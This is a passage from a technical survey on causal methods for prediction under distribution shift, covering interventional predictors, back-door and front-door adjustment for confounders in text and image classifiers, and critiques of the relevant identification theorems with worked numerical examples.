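|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 39.5 |
| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 44.4 |

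The surgery estimator had the lowest error in three of the eight cases. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that it tended to win where ordinary regression did badly, which is where a stable method ought to help. They group seasons 3 and 4 of each year as the hardest for regression, and the surgery estimator won in three of those four. In the remaining one, season 3 of the second year, it had the largest error in the table. Its average error over the eight cases is 34.7, against 33.9 for ordinary regression and 33.5 for anchor regression. Since the method is meant to limit the worst-case error but produced the largest one, either the assumed graph is wrong or the seasonal shifts are too mild for stability to help.

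### Intervention as a default

Yu and colleagues defend p(y | do(x)) as a sensible choice for developers who have no idea what the new regime will be. Such developers don't know p(u | x; test). If they fix the separate distributions of U and X and choose the joint distribution with the greatest entropy, roughly the one with the least extra structure, then U and X are independent and p(u | x) = p(u). If p(u) and p(y | x, u) haven't changed since training, the resulting prediction is p(y | do(x)).

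The argument picks a default rather than forecasting the new regime. It treats the training link between input and confounder as uninformative about the new one, which is reasonable if the link could change in any way but discards useful information if regimes usually resemble each other. In the binary example, if q fell only from 0.9 to 0.8, the training conditional would have a log loss of 0.51, compared with 0.55 for the interventional predictor.

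The argument also depends on the premise that p(u) stays the same. If the share of cases with u = 1 rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the correct interventional values would become 0.80 and 0.50, and the training values of 0.65 and 0.35 would both be too low by 0.15. Yu and colleagues mention a model trained on reviews from one part of the world and used in another, where customers behave differently and prefer different products. If U stands for the kind of customer and product, that sounds like a change in p(u), which the premise excludes.

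Training data can't show whether p(u) will change, but a sample of test labels might give a hint. In the binary example, the overall share of positive labels is 0.1 + 0.3 P(X = 1) + 0.5 P(U = 1), so if that share changed while the distribution of inputs didn't, p(u) must have changed. This inference assumes that the effects of the input and the confounder are additive. If the confounder's effect varied with the input, a change in the link between the two could change the share even if p(u) stayed the same.

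### When the label causes the input

If the label causes the input and the input has no effect on the label, setting the input doesn't change the distribution of the label, so p(y | do(x)) = p(y). For example, measles causes spots, but painting spots on people doesn't give them measles. Predicting p(y | do(x)) is therefore useless for diagnosis, because it gives everyone the same probability of having measles.

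Mao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that annotators label images after seeing them, but that assumption doesn't apply to a star rating chosen by the person who wrote the review.

The reply also creates a difficulty, because if annotators see only the image, hidden factors behind the image can affect the label only through what the annotators see. The graph then has no separate arrow from U to Y, p(y | x) equals p(y | do(x)), and the problem becomes ordinary covariate shift. For confounding to remain, annotators must also draw on something besides the image that is related to how the image came about. Mao and colleagues assume that the same hidden concepts shape both the picture and the annotator's understanding of, say, a waterbird. This may be true of some datasets, but it is an additional assumption that doesn't follow from the direction of labelling.

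The objection mostly doesn't apply to the surgery estimator. The estimator sets only aspirin by intervention, so it still uses chest pain, an effect of cancer, as evidence of cancer.

Christiansen and colleagues also offer a formal way around the problem. Suppose Y = f(X₁) + ξ and a second feature is an effect of the label, X₂ = k(Y) + noise. They substitute the first equation into the second, which removes the arrow from Y to X₂ and makes ξ a hidden common cause of both. The new model gives the same training distribution, and the same distributions when something shifts X₂. So a graph without arrows from label to input can be adequate for prediction even if it is causally wrong. The theory now applies, but the causal function it targets is still f(X₁), which ignores the information X₂ carries about Y.

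### What would it mean to set a text?

Setting a paragraph is harder to picture than setting a thermostat or a dose of aspirin. Yu and colleagues concede that do(x) may be ill-posed for raw text and other unstructured objects, citing a 2017 overview of causal feature learning by Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona.

One of their examples is scurvy. Lemons and oranges protected sailors because they contain vitamin C, but doctors once credited the acid and recommended other acidic fruit, which didn't work. Giving a sailor acidic fruit has no single effect, because the effect depends on which fruit it is. Likewise, an editor could make a review mention Amazon by inserting the word, or by rewriting a complaint so that it blames Amazon's delivery service. Only the second edit is likely to change how a reader would label the review.

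Having do(x) fix the entire string removes the ambiguity if the label comes from a reader, because we can give a reader any text. It works less well if the label is the writer's own satisfaction, which replacing the text afterwards wouldn't change. Almost no long text occurs twice, so a usable predictor also has to group texts by shared features, and we still have to ask whether those features are the right ones.

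Yu and colleagues define the intervention as setting a few vectors that a neural network computes from the text. They present the causal graph over these vectors as a way to design a training method, and don't claim that language really arises this way. This is reasonable, but it limits what an experiment can show. If the method works, that supports the training objective without showing that the vectors correspond to things one could actually set separately, as when one rewords a review without changing its meaning.

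### What the target gives up

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, rank stable predictors by how precisely they can remove an unstable arrow in a causal graph. Conditioning is the least precise method and may force the analyst to discard whole features. Intervening on a variable with the do-operator keeps more information, but it removes every arrow into that variable, even when only one may be unstable. Counterfactual quantities, such as the value a symptom would have had without the disease, can remove a single arrow, though estimating them generally takes stronger assumptions. Subbaswamy et al. also find that stable models protect worst-case performance, while unstable ones can do better on average.

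Christiansen and colleagues show that the causal function generally does not minimise worst-case error if every possible shift leaves the confounder's influence on the input intact, for instance by only adding a bounded amount to X. A non-causal predictor can then do better, but choosing it requires knowing the range of shifts. If the actual shifts fall within the anticipated range, its worst-case error is no higher than the causal function's, but outside that range it can be higher.

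Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, turn that range into a setting, γ. With labelled data from two environments, they choose the linear coefficients β that minimize

½ R₊(β) + (γ/2) R_Δ⁺(β).

Here R₊ is the sum of the squared errors in the two environments. The penalty R_Δ⁺ grows as β moves away from the coefficients at which the difference between the two errors is stationary (small changes in β barely affect it). Berarducci and colleagues prove that the whole expression equals the worst-case error over a set of distributions that widens with γ. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary least squares on the pooled data. As γ grows, the solution approaches a limit that has a causal meaning only under further invariance conditions, so the solution can be robust without having a causal interpretation.

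Another option is to use confounding to improve predictions. In *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025) write Y = βX + ε, where hidden causes make ε depend on X. The causal term is βX, but the best prediction is βX + E[ε | X]. They estimate both terms from labelled training data and use unlabelled inputs from the new domain to work out E[ε | X] there.

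Both approaches can recover accuracy lost by predicting with p(y | do(x)), but neither suits the shift in the binary example. García Meixide and Ríos Insua assume that X and ε have the same covariance in both domains, but in the example the covariance changes from 0.1 to −0.1. If the two training environments for Berarducci and colleagues' method have q = 0.9 and q = 0.7, X has the same distribution in both but a different relation to Y, so the coefficients that the penalty is based on don't exist.

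The case for the causal function is strongest when the confounder's influence on the input could change by an unknown amount. Christiansen and colleagues construct a linear model in which the training data determine the causal coefficient but not the scale of the hidden variable, and the input X becomes proportional to that variable in the new regime. If we predict with any other coefficient, there is a model that fits the training data equally well but under which our worst-case error exceeds the lowest achievable worst-case error by as much as we like.

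## Adjusting for a confounder recorded in training

In the binary example, three worlds produce the same training pairs (x, y) but different values of p(y | do(x)). We could tell them apart if the training data included the confounder u. Among training cases with x = 1 and u = 0, the share of positive labels is 0.40 if the input and the confounder both affect the label, 0.85 if only the input does, and about 0.06 if only the confounder does.

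A recorded confounder, usually written Z, might be the writer's gender or the hospital that a medical note came from. Suppose developers have Z for every training case but may not have it for the cases they later want to predict.

### The back-door formula

Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, borrowed a test from Pearl for whether a set of variables Z is enough to remove the confounding. Z satisfies the *back-door criterion* if

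- no variable in Z is a descendant of X, and
- Z blocks every path between X and Y that contains an arrow into X.

To see why this is enough, start by splitting the interventional prediction by the value of Z:

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(y | do(x), z) p(z | do(x)).

Setting x can't change Z, because Z isn't a descendant of X, so the last factor is just p(z). And among cases with the same z, no open path runs into X from behind, so it makes no difference whether we see x or set it. That turns the other factor into p(y | x, z) and gives the *back-door adjustment*:

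p(y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z).

Ordinary prediction averages the same quantities but weights them by p(z | x), so it gives 0.85 for x = 1 in the binary example, while the adjustment gives 0.65. When Z is recorded, every term in the adjustment comes from the training data.

Adjustment makes the estimate noisier. Of 1,000 training cases with x = 1, only about 100 have u = 0, yet the adjustment gives those 100 half the weight. If p(u) is treated as known, the adjusted estimate has a standard error of about 0.025, compared with 0.011 for the ordinary conditional. If x = 1 never occurred with u = 0, the adjusted estimate could not be computed, because there would be no cases to average for that combination.

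The sum runs over all values of Z, so a new case doesn't need a recorded z. If z is available, though, p(y | x, z) is the better prediction because, under the assumptions made so far, it is just as stable and uses more information.

### A text classifier that averages over the confounder

Landeiro and Culotta applied the formula to texts represented by which words they contain. Their method has four steps:

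1. Add two columns to the word data, one for z = 0 and one for z = 1. The column that matches the case gets the value v and the other gets 0.
2. Fit a logistic regression for the label on the words and the two columns, with a penalty on the squared weights.
3. Estimate p(z) by counting training cases.
4. For a new text, compute the label's probability once for each value of z, then average the results using p(z).

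Suppose the words in a text contribute 1 to the log-odds of a positive label, and the confounder contributes 1.5 if z = 1 and −1.5 if z = 0. The probability of a positive label is then 0.92 if z = 1 and 0.38 if z = 0. If both values of z are equally common, the adjusted prediction is the average of these probabilities, 0.65.

The two extra columns matter, even among thousands of words, because of the penalty. If men in the training data mostly live in New York, a regression without the gender columns spreads the effect of gender over many words that men or women tend to use. With the columns, the regression can assign that effect to them and put less weight on the gendered words.

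The value v controls the strength of this effect. A column with v = 10 needs a tenth of the weight that a column with v = 1 needs to contribute the same amount to the log-odds, so it incurs a hundredth of the penalty. Without a penalty, v would make no difference. Landeiro and Culotta describe the effect as deliberate "undertraining" of the words associated with Z.

They tested this on 6,000 Twitter users, predicting whether each lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. By choosing which users to include, they varied the link between gender and city separately in the training and test data. As the two links diverged, the accuracy of ordinary logistic regression fell from 85% to 60%. In one setting, adjustment raised accuracy from 60% to 81%. Under large shifts, the scaled version (v = 10) beat ordinary regression by about 20 points and the unscaled version (v = 1)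 by about 15. Most of the gain therefore came from the scaling, which isn't part of the back-door formula. When nothing shifted, the scaled version lost about 2 points.

The fitted weights are consistent with this account. When 90% of the New Yorkers in the training data were men, adjustment pushed the weights of words like "makeup" and "xoxo" close to zero, while words like "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of their weight.

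A simpler remedy is to discard training cases until the label and the confounder are independent. This did about as well as scaled adjustment under large shifts on Twitter data. It did roughly ten points worse than the other methods on movie reviews, where the confounder was whether the film was horror. Only 5% of the positive reviews were of horror films, so balancing the groups meant discarding most of the data.

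Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, added a way to choose v. They resampled the training data to create many artificial shifts, then picked the value with the best trade-off between average performance and variation across shifts. They also tested a naturally occurring shift, predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their tweets, with the topic (healthcare or not) as the confounder. They measured performance with F1, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged cases that are positive) and *recall* (the share of positive cases that the model flags). Ordinary regression's F1 fell from 0.785 with no shift to 0.64 at the largest shift, where the adjusted model scored about 8 points higher.

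Adjustment can also make predictions worse. In Yelp reviews, adjusting for the type of business improved F1 by up to 20% relative to ordinary regression, but adjusting for the reviewer's gender slightly reduced it. The reviews contain little information about gender (a classifier trained to detect it reached an F1 of only 0.64), so there was little confounding to remove, and the extra features probably increased overfitting.

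### Clinical notes from two sources

Medical datasets often pool notes from several institutions, and the institution can act as a confounder. In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) studied 4,405 social-history sections from patients' notes, labeled for whether they document drug abuse. The University of Washington supplied 2,528 of them, from chronic pain patients, and 41.1% were positive. The other 1,877 came from intensive-care patients in the public MIMIC-III database, and 19.8% were positive. Ding and colleagues think this gap reflects how the notes were sampled more than real differences in drug abuse. A classifier could still use the gap to make predictions by learning each institution's writing style.

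They trained on 2,000 notes at a time, with positive rates of 50% for Washington and 20% for MIMIC, and tested on 500. The ratio of the MIMIC rate to the Washington rate was therefore 0.4 in training. They varied this ratio and the mix of sources in the test data to create 1,287 settings, each repeated with five random samples. They applied Landeiro and Culotta's method, with v = 10, to both word-presence data and *embeddings* (lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text's meaning).

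The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. At the largest ratios, adjustment raised this area by 0.02–0.04 with word data and by 0.04–0.06 with embeddings, but it lowered the area by 0.01–0.02 at ratios below 0.4.

The asymmetry is roughly what we should expect, though Ding and colleagues say it raises questions about where the method applies. In training, a Washington style of writing is evidence of drug abuse. A ratio below 0.4 makes that evidence stronger than it was in training, so a model that uses it benefits. As the ratio rises toward 1 the evidence weakens, and above 1 the same style is evidence against drug abuse. The method's losses therefore come from ignoring a shortcut that has become more reliable.

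The gains must come from the different word weights that the regression learns when the source columns are present, not from the averaging step. In this regression the words and the source contribute additively to the log-odds, so the averaged probability always rises with the words' contribution. Averaging can therefore change the probabilities but not the order of the notes, and this measure depends only on the order.

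#### Later work with neural networks

The same research group has since tested larger models. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023) extended the framework to embeddings from Llama, a large language model. It measured robustness by the slope of performance against the size of the shift. A slope of zero means that performance does not change with the size of the shift.

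Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, fine-tuned all of BERT, an older language model, instead of fitting a regression to fixed embeddings. In training, positive labels were about four times as common in one group as in the other, and the test data reversed this. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group of cases where it did worst. The confounder is the source for the clinical notes and hate-speech posts. For the other datasets, it is whether a comment mentions Black people, whether a text is fiction, or the patient's sex.

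| Task | Ordinary training | Back-door adjustment | Discarding cases to balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Hate speech | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Toxic online comments | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

Adjustment did worse than ordinary training on three of the five tasks, including the clinical notes, where it had helped a logistic regression. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Tan and colleagues tuned the other two methods but ran adjustment with default settings. They left it out of their main comparison because they say it isn't meant for networks fine-tuned end to end. A possible explanation for the poor results is that the linear method depends on its penalty, whereas a fine-tuned network can infer the source from the text, and little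 in its training makes it use the supplied value of Z instead.

### Is the formula causal here?

Landeiro and Culotta say they do not attempt a causal interpretation, because it would be strange to claim that using a word causes someone to have a class label. They call their graph for text "non-causal", and Ding and colleagues do the same.

This caution is justified. Living in New York makes people type "brooklyn", so the label causes the text, as measles causes spots. The arrow from label to text is a path into X that no choice of Z can block, so the back-door criterion fails and the formula doesn't compute p(y | do(x)).

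The shift in these experiments also differs from the one considered so far. The argument for p(y | do(x)) as a stable target relied on p(y | x, z) staying fixed while the confounder's influence on the input changes. The experimenters instead changed p(y | z) by selecting cases according to their label and confounder, which generally changes p(y | x, z) too.

Bayes' rule gives a better explanation of why the method can still work. For a label that is 0 or 1, the log-odds of y = 1 given x and z are

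log [p(x | y = 1, z) / p(x | y = 0, z)] + log [p(y = 1 | z) / p(y = 0 | z)].

Selecting cases by label and confounder doesn't change p(x | y, z), the way people in each group write. So the first term, the evidence in the words, is the same in training and test, and only the second term changes. If the evidence in the words doesn't depend on z and is a weighted sum over words, a regression that includes Z can learn the right word weights and fit the second term with the Z columns. A regression without Z mixes the two terms.

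This justifies the word weights and the resulting ranking of cases, but not the final probabilities. Those still include the training value of the second term, which may be wrong at test time.

It is more plausible that the clinical notes influenced their labels, because medical students assigned the labels after reading the notes. But if the students judged only what was written in the notes, there would be no confounding to adjust for, as with annotators who see only a photograph.

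### Removing color from images of digits

In *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, Chaibub Neto (2020) starts from a graph in which the label causes the image. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. In training, 98% of the low digits are green and 98% of the high digits are red, so a classifier can do very well on the training data using color alone.

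Instead of averaging predictions over the confounder, the method subtracts the confounder's effect from the features. After training a neural network on the images, Chaibub Neto took the 16 numbers computed by its last hidden layer and fitted a linear regression to each:

feature = constant + a × label + b × color + residual.

Subtracting b × color leaves an estimate of what the feature would have been without color's influence. The regression has to include the label because the label is closely tied to color in training. Without the label, b would absorb most of the label's effect, and the subtraction would remove the useful signal along with color's influence. Chaibub Neto then trained a logistic regression on the corrected features.

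At test time, the method subtracts the same b × color from each new image's features. This requires the image's color but not its label, so unlike back-door adjustment, the method needs the confounder at test time as well as in training.

Across 100 repetitions, the share of test images with the usual color for their label ranged from 98% down to 10%. The ordinary network's accuracy fell steadily as this share dropped, while the adjusted classifier's stayed high. But at 98% and 90%, the ordinary network was more accurate, because color still predicted the label very well and the adjusted classifier couldn't use it.

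Chaibub Neto also balanced the training data by discarding images from the common combinations of digit and color and adding rotated copies of the rare ones. This helped, but accuracy still dropped considerably under the strongest shifts. Chaibub Neto attributes this drop to the features of the test images, which still vary with color because balancing changes only the training data.

The experiment suits the method unusually well because it has only one binary confounder, which is known without error for every image and always affects the pixels in the same way.

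### When nobody recorded the confounder

If Z is missing from the training data, one option is to predict it. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2017) trains a separate classifier to predict each Twitter user's gender, then uses the predictions as Z.

Wrong guesses weaken the apparent link between the label and the confounder, a problem called *attenuation bias*. The regression then gives the Z columns too little weight and leaves too much on the gendered words. Landeiro and Culotta tried two corrections:

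- **Confidence thresholding** drops training cases whose guess is uncertain. A threshold of 90% removed about half the data.
- **Correlation matching** estimates the true correlation as r = r′ √(1 + V_e/V_z), where r′ is the correlation between the label and the guesses, V_e is the variance of the errors in the guesses, and V_z is the variance of the confounder. It then changes some of the guesses to bring their correlation with the label closer to r.

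Thresholding helped only slightly. For predicting a user's city, correlation matching improved F1 by 10 to 15 points under the most extreme shifts, close to the result with the true genders. The gender classifier's own F1 was 0.784 in that test. When the classifier's F1 fell below about 0.65, correlation matching did worse than using the raw guesses. In a second task, predicting whether a user smokes, correlation matching lowered F1 by about 5 points when there was no shift.

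The back-door formula gives this procedure little support, because a guess of the confounder computed from the text is a descendant of the text, and the back-door criterion does not allow adjusting for such descendants. Later methods that infer confounders inside deep networks have a similar problem.

To guess a confounder, researchers must also decide which one to guess and know its value for some people. Landeiro and Culotta note that income, age, gender and ethnicity are rarely available and hard for annotators to judge. Even when they are available, the number of combinations grows quickly, and many may never occur in the training data. Tan and colleagues add that a shift in p(y | z) can't be identified if Z is entirely hidden and no recorded variable stands in for it. They recommend drawing the causal graph before collecting data, so researchers know what to record.

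That advice comes too late for most existing text. A company with Amazon and Yelp reviews can easily record which website each one came from, and adjusting for the website would correct for the word "Amazon". But the data has no column for the kind of product or customer behind each review.

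## Adjusting with a high-level variable and low-level features

When nobody has recorded the confounder, the text may contain a substitute. Suppose a reader labels each review based on a high-level variable C, such as the opinion it expresses, and the hidden confounder U is related to C only through low-level features Φ, such as which words appear. If we can compute both C and Φ from the text, we can adjust for Φ instead of U.

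Mao and colleagues proposed a method of this kind for photographs, and Yu and colleagues developed one for text. Their formulas look like front-door adjustment, a classical result.

### The front-door formula

Front-door adjustment works when the confounder is hidden but an intermediate variable escapes the confounding. In a textbook example, smoking (X) causes lung cancer (Y) by depositing tar (Z) in the lungs, and a hidden genetic trait makes people both more likely to smoke and more prone to cancer. Nobody has recorded the trait, so back-door adjustment is impossible. Jeong, Tian and Bareinboim (2022), in *Finding and Listing Front-door Adjustment Sets*, give three conditions under which Z can help:

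- Every directed path from X to Y passes through Z.
- No open path between X and Z begins with an arrow into X.
- X blocks every path between Z and Y that begins with an arrow into Z.

The effect is then

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(z | x) Σ_x′ p(y | x′, z) p(x′).

The first factor is the effect of smoking on tar, which needs no adjustment because nothing confounds it. The inner sum is the effect of tar on cancer. The path tar ← smoking ← trait → cancer confounds that effect, but conditioning on smoking blocks the path, so the inner sum is a back-door adjustment for smoking. In that sum, x′ runs over all the smoking levels in the population, regardless of the level x we set.

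### Deriving the adjustment for C

The simplest graph for a text classifier has four arrows: U → Φ, U → Y, Φ → C and C → Y. The input x determines both c and φ.

The derivation uses two of the three rules of the *do-calculus*, a system for rewriting expressions that contain do. In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013), Rule 2 lets us replace setting a variable with observing it if the other variables we condition on block every back-door path from it to the outcome. Rule 3 lets us delete an intervention that can't affect the outcome.

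1. **p(y | do(x)) = p(y | do(c), do(φ)).** Setting the whole input sets everything we compute from it. This step assumes that nothing else in the input affects the label.
2. **= p(y | do(c)).** By Rule 3, we can delete do(φ). Φ affects Y only through C, and we have already fixed C.
3. **= Σ_φ′ p(y | do(c), φ′) p(φ′ | do(c)).** This is the law of total probability.
4. **= Σ_φ′ p(y | do(c), φ′) p(φ′).** By Rule 3 again, setting C doesn't change Φ, because C is an effect of Φ.
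5. **= Σ_φ′ p(y | c, φ′) p(φ′).** By Rule 2, seeing c is as good as setting it. The only back-door path is C ← Φ ← U → Y, and Φ blocks it.

Steps 3 to 5 are an ordinary back-door adjustment for the effect of C on Y, with Φ as the recorded variable. U no longer appears, so we don't need to know what it is.

The link to the front-door formula appears if we imagine setting Φ alone. C then meets the three conditions for an intermediate variable, and

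p(y | do(φ)) = Σ_c p(c | φ) Σ_φ′ p(y | c, φ′) p(φ′).

The inner sum is the formula we just derived. Setting the whole input fixes c, so the outer sum has only one term. The method is therefore the second half of a front-door adjustment for Φ.

The method isn't a front-door adjustment for the whole input X, because that would require p(y | x′, c) for inputs x′ whose own high-level value differs from c, and no such combination exists if C is a function of X. In *Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Robust Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier version of the work on text, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) called the method a front-door adjustment, but the proof in the 2026 version uses the back-door criterion. Mao and colleagues say in a footnote that their representation resembles a front-door intermediate variable but isn't quite one.

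Whether each step of the derivation holds matters more than the formula's name. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) gives a graph in which the front-door formula is correct although the chosen variables fail the front-door criterion.

### A worked example

Let all four variables be 0 or 1, with P(U = 1) = 0.5. In training, Φ equals U with probability 0.9, and C equals Φ with probability 0.8. The label follows

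p(y = 1 | c, u) = 0.1 + 0.5c + 0.3u.

Consider a case with C = 1, so that the label's probability is 0.6 + 0.3u. If we also see Φ = 1, there is a 90% chance that U = 1, which gives 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87. With C alone, the chance that U = 1 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which gives 0.82. The adjustment averages the predictions for Φ = 1 and Φ = 0, which are equally common overall:

0.5 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.63 = 0.75.

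Now suppose that at test Φ equals U with probability only 0.1.

| Probability of y = 1 | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Given C = 1 and Φ = 1 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Given C = 1 and Φ = 0 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Given C = 1 alone | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Adjusted, C = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Leaving Φ out of the predictor reduces the instability but doesn't remove it. C is an effect of Φ, so it is still associated with U, and that association changes at test time. The adjusted value stays the same because it equals Σᵤ p(y | c, u) p(u), and the shift changes neither factor.

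The average log losses in training are 0.44 for the predictor that uses both features, 0.47 for C alone and 0.48 for the adjusted predictor. At test they are 0.78, 0.69 and 0.64, respectively. A constant prediction of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69, so the adjusted predictor still does better than a constant prediction after a severe shift, unlike in the earlier binary example.

But the yes-or-no decisions don't improve. All three predictors predict a positive label exactly when C = 1, so they are right 82% of the time in training and 68% at test. Adjustment changes decisions only if the confounder has a larger effect. If we swap the effects of C and U, so that p(y = 1 | c, u) = 0.1 + 0.3c + 0.5u, the predictor with both features follows Φ whenever Φ and C disagree. It is right 79% of the time in training and 39% at test. The adjusted predictor still follows C and is right 77% of the time in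 training and 53% at test.

### Two identification theorems

Mao and colleagues split an image into causal factors Z, such as the shape of a waterbird, and low-level signals W, such as patches of blue water or the texture of feathers. A neural network turns the image into a representation R. Their Theorem 1 is

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_r p̂(r | x) Σ_x′ p̂(y | r, x′) p(x′),

where the hats mark distributions that neural networks supply. It rests on three assumptions:

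- **Decomposition.** The image consists of Z and W, Z is a direct function of W, and the labeler relies on Z.
- **Sufficient representation.** R loses no information about Z, so two images with different causal factors never share a representation.
- **Selective prediction.** Given the representation of one image and a second image x′, the network predicts what the true labeler would say about the first image's Z combined with the second image's W.

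The proof follows the steps above, with Z in place of C and W in place of Φ, and reaches Σ_w′ p(y | z, w′) p(w′). The last two assumptions then allow r to replace z and x′ to replace w′. This step relies mostly on selective prediction. R may well contain the background as well as the bird, but the theorem assumes that the network takes only the bird from R and takes the background from x′.

Theorem 4.6 of Yu and colleagues is

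p(y | do(x)) = Σ_φ′,x′ p(y | c, φ′) p(φ′ | x′) p(x′).

This is the formula from the derivation, with φ′ sampled by picking a text x′ at random and computing its low-level features. The proof starts with two representations of the input, R₀ from a frozen pretrained language model and R₁ from a copy fine-tuned on the labeled data. Setting x sets R₀, R₁ and Φ, and therefore also C, which is a function of R₀ and R₁. The graph then justifies dropping every intervention except do(c), and back-door adjustment gives the formula. A companion result, Theorem 4.5, is supposed to show that C can be recovered from the two representations.

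| | Mao and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| High-level variable | Z, what the labeler looks at | C, what determines the label |
| Low-level features | W, patches and textures | Φ, computed from word embeddings |
| Source of the high-level variable | The prediction network must pick it out of R | A learned mapping from R₀ and R₁ |
| What the shift changes | How the image arises | A hidden variable that affects only R₁ |

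Both theorems establish what the formula computes if the variables play their assigned roles, but neither shows that training a network gives the variables those roles.

### Can we split the input this way?

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition relies on strong assumptions about how images arise and may fail in some settings, though they think it approximates many practical ones. Yu and colleagues claim less, since they use their graph to design a training objective and don't treat it as a description of text. The identification results serve as motivation, and robustness has to be established by experiment.

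This addresses the complaint that the graph is unrealistic, but it gives up the guarantee that the trained classifier estimates p(y | do(x)), because Theorem 4.6 applies only if the graph describes the text.

The arrow from Φ to C needs a separate justification. Yu and colleagues argue that high-level properties emerge from low-level ones, as the temperature of a gas summarizes the motion of its particles. Changing the motion changes the temperature. But temperature consists in that motion, so nobody can change it without changing how the particles move. Setting C without changing Φ seems impossible for the same reason. For example, it could mean changing the opinion in a review without changing its words.

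The direction of this arrow also affects the results. A displeased writer chooses displeased words, so it is at least as natural to draw C → Φ. Φ would then be a collider on C → Φ ← U → Y, and adjusting for it would open that path. Suppose C is 1 half the time, independently of U, and Φ = 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.4c + 0.4u. There is then no confounding to remove, and with the label probabilities of the worked example, p(y | c) already gives the correct interventional value for C = 1, which is 0.75. The adjustment formula gives 0.72, so the adjustment introduces a small error.

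### Other influences on the label

Step 2 of the derivation assumes that Φ affects the label only through C. Suppose instead that Φ = 1 also raises the probability of a positive label by 0.1 directly. For C = 1, the correct interventional value would be 0.85 if Φ = 1 and 0.75 if Φ = 0, but the formula gives 0.80 for both.

When Φ contains word embeddings, this assumption is plausible only if C already includes whatever a word like "terrible" contributes to the opinion, since such words surely influence the reader. If the learned C misses part of the opinion, the adjustment averages that part away along with the spurious cues.

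Yu and colleagues reply that their experiments deliberately violate the graph's assumptions, with imperfect mediation and additional spurious paths, and that the method still helps. This is evidence that training can work despite some violations, but it doesn't make the formula correct when they occur.

Step 5 assumes that no hidden cause affects both C and Y except through Φ. This may not hold in the review example, because the kind of product (U) influences how satisfied a customer is, and so the opinion in the review, not just incidental words like "Amazon". If U also affects the label by another route, C ← U → Y is a back-door path that Φ doesn't block. For example, if C equals U, rather than Φ, with probability 0.8, the formula gives 0.79 for C = 1, while the correct value is still 0.75.

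A better formula wouldn't solve this problem. According to *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), the do-calculus is complete, meaning that if its rules can't remove the do-operator, the graph and the observed data don't determine the effect. This happens when C and Y share an unblocked hidden cause, or when Φ directly affects Y and U affects both Φ and Y.

Mao and colleagues reply that Z is a direct function of W, so any hidden influence on Z must pass through W. This holds if W includes every low-level detail of the image. But then w determines z, so the data contain none of the examples the formula requires, in which one image's z appears with another image's w′. A coarser W allows more combinations but may miss some of the confounder's influence on Z. So Φ or W has to be detailed enough to block the confounding but coarse enough that C or Z can still vary.

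### Recovering C from two views

For the recovery of C, Yu and colleagues rely on Theorem 4.4 of von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. That theorem supposes that every observation x = f(c, s) arises from content c and style s. A second view, x̃ = f(c, s̃), has the same content but a different style, as when somebody crops or recolors a photograph. An encoder g, whose output has as many dimensions as the content, learns to minimize

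E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term is small when the two views produce similar outputs, so minimizing it trains the encoder to ignore anything that differs between them. A constant output would make this term zero, so the second term favors high *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the outputs are. The encoder must use the content to spread out its outputs while keeping those of the two views similar.

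According to the theorem, g(x) = h(c) at the minimum for some invertible function h, so the encoder keeps all of the content and none of the style. We don't learn h, but we can adjust without it because conditioning on h(c) is the same as conditioning on c.

The proof requires several conditions:

- The function f is smooth and invertible, has a smooth inverse and is the same for both views.
- Content and style are continuous, with positive probability density almost everywhere.
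- The content is identical in both views, while every style variable has some chance of changing.
- The developer knows how many dimensions the content has.
- The encoder reaches the global minimum, with unlimited data.

In simulations that met most of these conditions, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict the true content from the encoder's output almost perfectly, explaining 98% to 100% of the content's variation (R² between 0.98 and 1.00).

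Yu and colleagues use the frozen and fine-tuned representations of the same text as the two views. These come from different networks, so it is doubtful that a single f generates both views, as the theorem requires. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) proves a version that fits better, in which each view has its own generating function and its own private variables, as with an image and its caption. But this version uses a separate encoder for each view, while Yu and colleagues apply one mapping to both.

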